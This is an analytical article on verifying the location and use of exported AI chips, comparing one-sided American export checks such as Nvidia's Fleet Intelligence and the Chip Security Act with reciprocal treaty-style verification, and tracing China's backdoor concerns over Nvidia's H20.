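# Should Chip Verification Bind Only the Buyer? One-Sided and Reciprocal Checks on AI Compute

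## What does it mean to verify only the buyer's chips?

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The largest models need thousands of them working together in data centres, and only a few firms, most prominently the American company Nvidia, design the advanced ones. Chip verification means confirming where a chip is after it has been sold, and perhaps also how much work it is doing and what kind. The United States restricts the sale of its best chips to China and is moving towards requiring verification as a condition of selling them elsewhere. Foreign governments have no matching right to check the chips in American data centres. Whether China and other buyers would accept such terms, and what equal terms would require, are open questions.

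On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. A provider with Nvidia chips near Kuala Lumpur, for example, would install a small program on its machines. As Nvidia describes the service, the program streams readings on power, temperature and faults to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. On recent chips, it also sends signed measurements to an Nvidia server, which checks whether the chip is genuine and unaltered and returns a pass or fail. A provider in Virginia with the same chips can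 install the same program, but the new requirement does not apply to it, and it does not have to send readings to an office in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

It is less clear who receives the location data. In early November, when the requirement covered only South-East Asian companies that wanted official partner status, Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the tool did not by default oblige customers to share locations with Nvidia or the US government. A spokesman had said earlier that regulators who wanted such data would ask the users directly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* likewise reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. On that account, the Malaysian provider keeps the evidence and produces it when American officials ask, so the obligation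 is still one-sided.

Under one-sided verification, the buyer's imported chips are subject to checks, but the buyer cannot check the seller's own compute. "Compute" here means the AI chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. The seller is the state whose companies supply the chips, mostly the United States, and the buyer is the state or company that imports them.

American officials want the checks because they do not trust the paperwork. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the usual reasons for controlling the chips: hostile actors could use advanced AI for cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons or mass surveillance. Governments also want a lead in the most powerful chips for the advantage it gives them over other countries, according to C4ADS (2026),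 a non-profit that traces illicit trade. The Commerce Department imposed sweeping restrictions on sales to China in October 2022 and has widened them since. But CNAS wrote that officials had no reliable way to learn who held a chip once it had left the country. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A daily check might have caught this, though a single inspection could not have.

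### How a chip shows where it is

Location verification means confirming roughly where a chip is, and most proposals favour doing this by timing a signal. Each chip holds a secret key. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its key. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip answered, and records how long the round trip took. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

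Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip lies within 5 × 300 = 1,500 km of the landmark. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the maximum distance to 1,000 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, a circle of 1,500 km includes all of peninsular Malaysia and stops short of the Chinese mainland. The export officer then knows that the chip is not in mainland China, which is all she needs to know, although she cannot tell whether it is in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur.

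The choice between the speed of light in fibre and in a vacuum matters more as the delay grows. A 20-millisecond round trip to a server in Singapore puts a chip within 2,000 km at the fibre speed or 3,000 km at the vacuum speed, so only the fibre speed would rule out Guangzhou, some 2,600 km away. An owner with an ordinary internet connection is limited to the fibre speed, but one with a radio or satellite link might beat it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, treats the vacuum speed as the worst-case bound because no signal can exceed it.

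A strict test can fail honest owners. A cheat can delay a chip's reply to make it look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Congestion and roundabout routing have the same effect by accident. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km, when the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km. A chip that is where it should be may therefore reply too slowly to pass. After a moderate amount of experimentation with real delays, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases if the test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Closer landmarks and better calibration would help.

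Satellite positioning would be far more precise, but its signals are weak inside data centres, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Timing is harder to fake as long as the key stays inside the chip. If an owner extracted the key and copied it to a machine in Singapore, that machine could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

IAPS estimated that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Another IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is much higher, at 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Either sum is small compared with the value of the chips. The most recent assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),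 judges the cost feasible but not trivial. It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, and recommends physical inspections to follow up those leads. It also says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

### What else a check can cover

Location is the least intrusive thing a seller might want to check. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature that reports on or limits a chip's use. The proposals are listed below, roughly from least to most intrusive.

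| Check | What the checking side gains | How it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The chip is within some distance of a known server | Timed, signed replies |
| Identity | This is the chip that the seller shipped, with its firmware unaltered | Signed measurements, as in Fleet Intelligence |
| Amount of compute | The number of operations in a training run | Counting operations across linked chips |
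| Kind of workload | Whether the owner is training a model, or on what type of data | A monitor beside the chip, or logs open to an auditor |
| Permission to run | The power to slow or stop the chip | An operating licence that expires |

The order is only approximate. Location depends on identity, since an unsigned reply could come from any machine. Permission to run is at the bottom because of the power it gives the issuer, though it need not disclose anything. CNAS describes an offline operating licence, a signed permission that the chip uses up as it performs operations. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or switches off. The issuer can therefore halt the data centre without learning anything about the owner's work. A count of operations discloses commercially sensitive information but does not stop any chip from running.

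The lower rows are also further from practice. Nvidia already sells chips that can sign measurements, but counting operations across many chips exists only as a design. CNAS also warned in 2024 that manufacturers do not generally build commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

### Five things "reciprocal" can mean

Under reciprocal verification, the seller's and buyer's compute face the same checks, and each side can confirm the results. Negotiators could make some terms reciprocal and others one-sided. These terms include whose chips carry the verification feature, which rule the check applies, who holds the keys and sees the data, who may inspect the device, and what happens after a violation.

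Putting the same feature in the buyer's and the seller's chips is easy, and much of this has already happened. NVIDIA documents its signing feature for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chip in general, with no separate export version, and Lambda, an American cloud company, was an early user of Fleet Intelligence. But the buyer and the seller have different obligations. Even if Congress required the feature in every chip sold at home or abroad, Malaysia would still have no way to learn anything about a data centre in Virginia.

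The rule is harder to equalise, because the same wording can restrict one side and not the other. An American data centre gives up nothing by proving that its chips are not in China, whereas an agreed limit on the size of training runs would bind anyone who wants to train large models. Sometimes the rules openly differ for each side. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying users with American headquarters, subject to reporting. Two data centres in Malaysia can therefore face different rules because of who owns them.

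Even if both sides' chips carried the feature and were subject to the same rule, somebody would still have to run the servers. In Fleet Intelligence, the chip's signature rests on certificates that trace back to Nvidia, and an Nvidia service decides whether it passes. CSET would prefer that a trusted third party operate the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest, but it has in mind one certified by BIS. That might satisfy an American chip company's rivals, but it would do little for Beijing. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the difficulty for treaties: rival governments may not find any single body to which they would all give such full access to their AI programmes. They propose a device on the chip, the FlexHEG, that would check agreed rules and disclose little beyond compliance.

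Unless such a device is open to inspection, the buyer has to trust the seller's word about what is inside it. A buyer can take apart an imported chip, but it lacks the design files. Petrie and Aarne point out that auditors find it harder to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated, open component. The seller knows the design but cannot see the buyer's machine room. Nvidia partly makes up for this by sending staff to customers' sites after shipment, and the US government conducts its own end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that goods are where the buyer declared them and used as it promised. A seller could publish every detail of its verification feature and still admit no foreign visitors to any American site. This would be a form of reciprocity and would partly answer fears of a hidden back door, but a rival government probably has a different form in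 mind.

The consequences of a violation may be the most one-sided part. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce its requirement or what penalties it will apply, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. An obvious penalty would be to withdraw partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the American bill of that name, quotes the bill as not requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but the seller can always refuse the next shipment. A buyer that caught an American company breaking the same rule would not have that option, unless it controlled something else that the United States needed.

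Petrie and Aarne make a related distinction about the hardware. Tampering only has to leave visible traces if the aim is to verify, but guaranteeing future conduct requires a casing that can permanently disable the chip when someone attacks it. Two governments might agree to make tampering visible but disagree about whether the casing should be able to disable the chip.

### Catching smugglers and keeping a mutual promise

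Verification can help counter chip smuggling or check compliance with future international agreements, and writers often name these purposes together. CNAS, for example, proposes the same family of mechanisms for both. The value of demanding reciprocity depends on which purpose verification is meant to serve.

Export enforcement holds buyers to a condition of sale, which is that they will not pass the chips on to forbidden users. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia, complained that honest buyers now face a new layer of compliance. He also said that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped to get chips approved. The condition makes sense without matching checks on American data centres, because the seller made no promise about them that a buyer could check.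 A buyer may still object to who sees its data, or to a device it cannot examine. Those objections deserve answers, but foreign access to American compute would answer neither.

One-sided checks undermine a mutual promise of restraint in a way that they do not undermine a sale. Suppose the United States and China each agreed not to train models above a certain size, and each received only the other's restraint in return. If American inspectors could confirm China's compliance but China had to take America's on trust, China would be limiting its own training without knowing whether the United States was doing the same. A government that suspected cheating would then have good reason to cheat first.

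Treaty verification is also more technically demanding. IAPS sorts adversaries by how much they will spend and whether they mind being caught. It puts treaty verification in the hardest class, where adversaries will spend heavily and do not care about discovery, and calls for provably secure hardware or software in those cases. Checking location would do little to verify a treaty about training, since an owner can break the agreement while keeping every chip where it was declared. A check built into American exports also covers only those chips. The chips Huawei makes for the Chinese market would have no such check unless Beijing agreed to add one.

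Some measures presented as export enforcement also monitor or restrict AI development. IAPS suggests that regulators with finer location data could spot large clusters of chips and roughly estimate the size of the models their owners train, which goes well beyond checking whether a chip is in China. CNAS describes a limit, adjustable by the exporter, on how many exported chips can communicate at high speed, so that buyers cannot link them to train the most advanced models. This makes a restriction on AI development a condition of sale. A buyer under such a limit has much the same grievance as a party to a one-sided treaty, and the seller cannot answer it by citing the need to prevent smuggling.

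## Which chips do the current American rules and bills cover?

American rules on checking AI chips apply almost entirely to chips outside the United States. They are part of export law, so they take effect when a chip leaves the country, when an owner abroad resells it, or, in some cases, when that owner rents out its computing power. The broadest proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 as H.R. 3447 in the House and S. 1705 in the Senate. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, but negotiators had reportedly agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

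### What the Chip Security Act would require

In June, Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican leading the effort in the House, proposed adding the whole Act to the House defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The amendment covers AI chips that fall under certain existing export-control codes, the computers that contain them, and close equivalents. It leaves out ordinary central processors, network-switch chips and any chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

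Huizenga's bill would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, or transfers within a foreign country. If a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur bought covered chips, the requirement would apply when the chips shipped and again if the company resold them to a firm in Jakarta or elsewhere in Kuala Lumpur. A company in Virginia that bought the same chips would face the requirement only if it sent them abroad. The bill states that it does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to covered chips in the United States.

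The mechanism has to show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other that Commerce adds. A Chinese company would face the checks as a lawful buyer only if Washington let it buy a covered chip. The AI Overwatch Act, a companion bill, aims to stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. For now, the checks would therefore fall mainly on buyers in other countries, such as Malaysia and Singapore, though Beijing has its own objections to them.

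Commerce could accept four kinds of mechanism:

- Auditors visit the approved site periodically and count the chips.
- A company signs a periodic statement that it can account for all of its chips.
- The chips answer timed signals, or "pings", from a trusted landmark server.
- Commerce approves some other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

The second option favours American owners. Only a company with American headquarters, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce judges reliable may sign the statement, and the American company must certify that it controls the chips through operation, repair and disposal. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and parties. An American cloud company in Malaysia might therefore only have to sign statements, while a Malaysian company there would have to answer pings.

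The text gives limited assurance to buyers who fear a remote shutdown. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, but it does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them either. The same clause preserves Commerce's other export powers, which a later administration could use to ask for more.

Buyers also have some indirect leverage. Commerce must assess every year how competitive foreign chips are, and it may waive the Act's requirements if they burden American competitiveness and enough foreign chips are on sale without such checks. It must also meet other conditions and give Congress 30 days' notice with figures. If enough customers in South-East Asia bought Chinese chips to avoid the checks, they would strengthen the case for a waiver.

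The Act has become looser since 2025. The table compares the June 2026 text with the original bill, which is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025).

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Method | Location verification | Audits, statements, pings or another method |
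| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce may require reports |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Study of "workload verification methods" | Compulsory | Not mentioned |

The last change matters most for reciprocity. Workload verification means checking what a chip is computing, and an agreement to limit training would need it. Under the June text, Congress would no longer ask the Commerce Department to study workload verification, though the department still could, because the text allows it to examine any method it thinks appropriate.

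Companies might have to tell BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, when they found evidence of tampering, or when a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was outside the forbidden countries after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply that information.

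Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. She is a blogger who admits she has no legal experience, but her point is reasonable. However, the record would list only chips abroad, and the Act does not provide for the matching record of chips in the United States that a treaty partner would need. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which gives a cheat time to move things before the auditors arrive. The case of the smuggler's shell company in Malaysia suggests she is right to worry.

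Her other complaint is about speed. If the president signed the Act in late December 2026, Commerce would owe Congress a report on possible mechanisms by late July 2027 and draft regulations by late September. The requirement would follow by December 2027. Commerce would finish its first assessment of stronger mechanisms by December 2028 and could then take until the end of 2030 to require any of them. Commerce could act sooner than these deadlines.

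### How near the bill is to becoming law

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Supporters then tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of them, Huizenga (2025), had drafted a similar addition to the previous year's bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*.

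*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two related bills, and that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers without endorsing them. The House passed its version without comparable chip provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Support for the chip measures grew in November after a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

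On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to put all three bills in the final package, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They also said the bills had changed little. Negotiators had not yet published the text, and both chambers still had to vote on it, so the final version may differ from Huizenga's in ways that matter to buyers, such as which reports are compulsory. In 2025 a lobbying campaign by Nvidia, backed by the White House, got another chip measure removed from the defence bill, but Eastland wrote that this year's bills had survived the stage at which the administration usually presses for changes.

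Kasanmascheff explains that, under a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November, a company needs a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in countries including China. A data centre operator can also need a licence if it begins supplying such computing power to a Chinese firm with covered chips already in its data centre. The rule can therefore affect chips that have been in Malaysia for years. The Chip Security Act's main requirement would apply only when chips move, but the Act would also let Commerce verify the ownership and location of chips that companies "exported" in the past, which may include chips sold before the Act.

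### Fleet Intelligence and the industry's objections

On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers must use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* lists Nvidia's other commitments: limits on the types and quantities of chips it exports, checks on customers' sites after delivery, and a new chief compliance officer. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 chips, but not all of them are foreign chips under compulsory checks, because customers, some of them American, were using the tool before the requirement existed.

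The requirement is also narrower than the Act, because it applies only to Nvidia's chips and certain cloud companies, while the Act would also cover Nvidia's American competitor AMD and every kind of buyer abroad. But it is stricter about method, because customers must use the tool Nvidia has chosen, while the Act would leave room for audits or signed statements instead.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a different account, which Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, gave to *MIT Technology Review*. He said that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do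 this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

A remark that a bill's cosponsor recalls from private meetings would be weak evidence on its own, but the later decision to impose Fleet Intelligence makes it much more credible, at least for location checks on customers who cooperate. According to Infobae, Nvidia presented the tool in December 2025 and confirmed to Reuters that it could already show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. The infeasibility objection is also weaker against a bill that lets Commerce accept audits than against the 2025 version, which allowed 180 days to put location verification on every exported chip.

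It is unclear whether the checks would catch a determined smuggler. CSET compared pings with inventory software, video inspections and posting chips back for examination, and judged pings the most robust way to locate a chip. Pings also cost less than visits as the number of chips grows. CSET would let each company choose its method at first, then have BIS mandate the best ones, if any, after a period of testing. It would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, since responsibility could otherwise get lost over several resales. Huizenga's text allows this phased approach but does not require a single responsible body.

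Nvidia also objects that smuggling is too small to matter. In an October statement that Infobae quotes, it called the diversion that officials and reporters had found "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has. CSET answers this only in part, calling the diversion of chips to China indisputable but conceding that nobody knows the volume.

Cost is a weaker objection. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version the House committee approved would cost $12 million over 2026–2031, to pay for ten officials at BIS at about $240,000 a year each. Firms that make, sell or transfer the chips but need no export licence would have to supply information on request. The office expected them to have it already, and put their cost below $214 million a year, the threshold at which the law treats a private mandate as expensive. This estimate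 excludes what licensed exporters would spend on the mechanisms themselves, because the office does not count conditions on an export licence as mandates.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

The Chip Security Act would let Commerce locate a chip but would not let anyone turn it off. Infobae reports that Foster will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This is the operating licence in the bottom row of the table of checks above. Foster's party will control the House from January, but its leaders may not take up his idea.

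Foster has not made clear whether American owners would need licences too. The phrase "advanced processors" in the reported plan could mean all such chips, which would make his bill the first of these measures to cover chips that stay in the United States, or only exported ones, as in the Act he already cosponsors.

The difference matters much more to American companies than to foreign governments. If every chip needed a licence, an American cloud company and its Malaysian rival would face the same rule, which would remove one complaint about unfair competition. But an American agency would presumably still issue the licences, so Washington could stop a data centre in Malaysia by letting its licences expire, while Malaysia could not do the same to one in Virginia. Chip owners would be treated equally, but verification between states would not be reciprocal.

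### What American compute faces instead

Most oversight of American AI companies concerns the company or the model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would set a federal minimum for the safeguards on powerful models. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would generally leave states free to enforce laws that protect the public at least as well, according to Kasanmascheff. State laws on frontier developers put duties on the firms that build the models. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, as is some laboratories' agreement to admit outside evaluators.

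The European Union comes closest to being a foreign government with power over American developers. Under its AI Act, regulators can ask companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe how they trained those models, including how much compute they used. A company can avoid this by not offering the model there. Regulators would learn how that model was trained, but not what else the company's chips were doing. The law also gives China no right to ask for this information.

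The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, might cover chips on American soil. It would let Commerce require licences for remote access to covered equipment whose use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. As Kasanmascheff describes it, the power is not limited to equipment abroad, so it might apply to a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese customer. Even then, an American regulator would be checking a foreign customer, and Beijing would learn nothing about the data centre's work for American customers.

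### Who owns the chips

Estimates of who owns the world's AI chips give an idea of how much compute these arrangements leave unchecked. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million, about 5.5 per cent, to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

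The Chinese share could be higher than 5.5 per cent, since smuggled chips may be among the 3.36 million with no known owner. Not all of those belong to Chinese organisations, but even if they did, China would own 22 per cent of the total. If the large companies that Epoch identified are mostly American, as seems likely, identical checks on both countries would expose far more American hardware than Chinese. The 100,000 chips under Fleet Intelligence are about 0.5 per cent of the total, if both figures count physical chips.

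These numbers are broken down by who owns the chips, but the Chip Security Act applies according to where they are. It would cover an American company's chips in Malaysia but not its chips in Virginia. The Standard explains that some Chinese companies rent time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying their own, and the numbers attribute those chips to the owner of the hardware. If the total is a count of physical chips, 5.5 per cent probably overstates China's share of the world's computing power, because American rules have kept the most powerful chips from being sold there legally.

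A rival government can learn something about American compute without permission. Epoch used building permits, company documents and satellite images to find facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large facilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists and roughly how big it is, but not whether its owner is training a model or how large that model is.

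## How has China responded to checks on imported chips?

China objected to American chip tracking well before any tracking rule existed. In July 2025, less than three months after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a Chinese regulator asked Nvidia to show that the H20, a chip it had designed for China to comply with American export limits, contained no hidden controls. Since then Chinese officials have discouraged purchases of the H20, taken a milder line on a more powerful chip and protested when Washington moved to restrict access. They have mostly complained about what might be inside the imported chips and about how Washington treats Chinese companies. Few, if any, seem to have asked to check American compute in return.

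### The summons over the H20

The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Around the time of the reversal, China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public that foreign chips, devices and software might contain back doors, or hidden ways around security controls. *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article from Geopolitechs, dates the notice to 21 July, but Schneider and Zhang's *H20 Hate From Official China* dates it to 15 July. In Geopolitechs' translation, the ministry warned that a manufacturer could send a signal to turn on a camera or make a device collect data and send it back. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

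On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. The CAC said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the aim was to protect Chinese users' data under the laws on network security, data security and personal information.

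Geopolitechs thought the reference to American location proposals set this case apart from earlier Chinese action against chip companies. The White House had also told agencies, in a plan published the week before, to explore location verification on advanced chips. Neither the plan nor the bill had yet required Nvidia to add anything to the H20. Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

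A summons is not normally a penalty in Chinese law. Geopolitechs notes that the laws the CAC cited would allow fines on a company of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. That is trivial compared with the value of the hundreds of thousands of H20s that Nvidia expected to sell, according to Tang (2025) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much larger threat. In 2023, the American memory-chip maker Micron failed a CAC review that took 51 days. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and private firms became wary of them too. The CAC had not opened such a review of Nvidia, and experts quoted in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* described the meeting as an early supervisory step. Another Chinese regulator had been investigating Nvidia for antitrust violations since December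 2024.

### Who asked "How can I trust you, Nvidia?"

The day after the summons, news outlets around the world reported that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had published a commentary called "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, says the piece never ran in the printed newspaper. Meng Fanzhe, an editor on the paper's commentary page, wrote it for a WeChat account called People's Daily Commentary, where it appeared with a video. He signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy", not as a "People's Daily commentator", the title the paper uses for commentaries that express the leadership's agreed view.

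China Media Project's correction is convincing about where the piece appeared, because it identifies the account, the author and his wording, while the Reuters report in The Standard simply attributes a demand for "convincing security proofs" to the People's Daily. But the group's joke that the newspaper's criticism "never happened" goes too far. An editor of the paper wrote the piece for an account with the paper's name on it, and China Media Project itself calls the piece official in important ways. It was probably a sanctioned attack meant to spread on social media, with less authority than a printed editorial. On its own, it is poor evidence of what China's leaders had decided.

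Schneider and Zhang nonetheless infer that somebody above the level of a single ministry had approved the campaign. They point to the security ministry's notice, the CAC's summons and an article published on the weekend of 9–10 August by Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The article argued that the H20 might contain back doors in both hardware and software. It said that a hidden circuit might shut the chip down when it reached some physical threshold, that someone might have altered the firmware that starts the chip, and that updates to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, might carry vulnerabilities.

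Yuyuan Tantian also criticized the H20 on grounds other than security. It said the chip was inadequate for training models with a trillion parameters and wasted energy, performing 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt when comparable advanced chips reached 0.5 to 1.0. It concluded that consumers could choose not to buy a chip that was neither green, advanced nor safe.

### What Chinese writers took from American proposals

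The CAC attributed its claim that the technology was "mature" to American experts it did not name. The fullest technical account in the Chinese press, *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (Ma and Wu, 2025), in the state-run Global Times, repeats the claim without naming an expert or a study. It does name Congressman Bill Foster, who it says favoured remotely preventing unlicensed chips from starting. According to Techedt (2025), Yuyuan Tantian cited the bill of May 2025 and an American surveillance scheme of 1992. These sources do not establish which American research on chip controls the Chinese writers had read.

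Analysts at Qi An Xin, a Chinese security company, told Ma and Wu that a chip's start-up program could check its location or authorisation, and that a chip that failed the check could refuse to start, run more slowly or lose some of its functions. This is close to the operating licence that CNAS, an American think tank, described in 2024, though CNAS presented it as something to develop. Foster was more confident that the technology was available. Tang quotes him as saying, when he introduced the bill, "I know that we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. He was trying to win votes in Congress, but his remark could also support suspicion in Beijing.

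Chinese writers inferred that the H20 might already contain such features because Americans wanted them and knew how to build them. This does not follow, and the bill is some evidence against it, since Congress would have less need to require a feature that every chip already had. But Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told Ma and Wu that intelligence agencies could plant a back door without the manufacturer's cooperation, citing altered firmware in an American company's new hard disks. He also thought software was the easier route, because a driver update could hide code that worked out a machine's location from nearby Wi-Fi networks, and few customers could inspect every update.

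Ma and Wu's historical examples vary in strength. They cite the Clipper chip of 1993, which gave American agencies a way to listen to encrypted telephone calls until researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia had used the same example on 5 August to argue against building back doors into chips, so both sides drew the same lesson from it. Ma and Wu also cite a hidden setting that Russian researchers found in Intel's management engine, a small processor inside its chips, and suggest that American intelligence asked for it. But the setting turns the engine off, which would remove a possible route into the computer, so it is weak evidence of a back door.

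Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said that most of the H20's design was secret and its key drivers and firmware were closed, which made it difficult to check quickly for a back door. This does not show that one exists, but it does mean that Nvidia was asking Chinese buyers to trust its denial while American officials were asking for something better than buyers' paperwork.

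Reuters then reported, on 13 August, that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. Schneider and Zhang took this as a sign that China's security services were "onto something". The tracking showed that Washington was willing to track chips covertly, but not that Nvidia had put a tracker in the H20's circuits. Writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Durdu (2025) argued in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* that trackers in shipments let Washington enforce its rules without building surveillance into the chip. She accepted that "prudent export control" could be legitimate.

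### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese authorities soon followed their warnings with notices to companies. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the notices discouraged a range of firms from using the H20, most strongly for government or national-security work by state or private companies. In the same month, Tencent said that it had enough processors and no plans to buy H20s, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025) reported that Chinese cybersecurity experts had called for stricter reviews of imported chips.

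Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips remained. Schneider and Zhang cite a Financial Times report that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. A Chinese data-centre operator told the newspaper that buying Nvidia's H20s when domestic chips existed had become "politically incorrect". Schneider and Zhang expected Beijing to relax its stance if reliance on Huawei left Chinese developers far behind, and to tolerate their use of Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

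In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with nearly six times the performance of the H20, and that the American government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. Asia Times reported a marked change of tone in China. Before the announcement, commentators had called the H200 a "sugar-coated bullet", Mao Zedong's phrase for a tempting gift that corrupts the person who accepts it. Afterwards several favoured a "two-track" approach, in which companies would train models on H200s and run them on Chinese chips. The IT Times, a Shanghai publication, quoted an unnamed expert who said that large technology firms were preparing to order close to 100,000 H200s. The foreign ministry said only that China favoured cooperation that benefited both countries.

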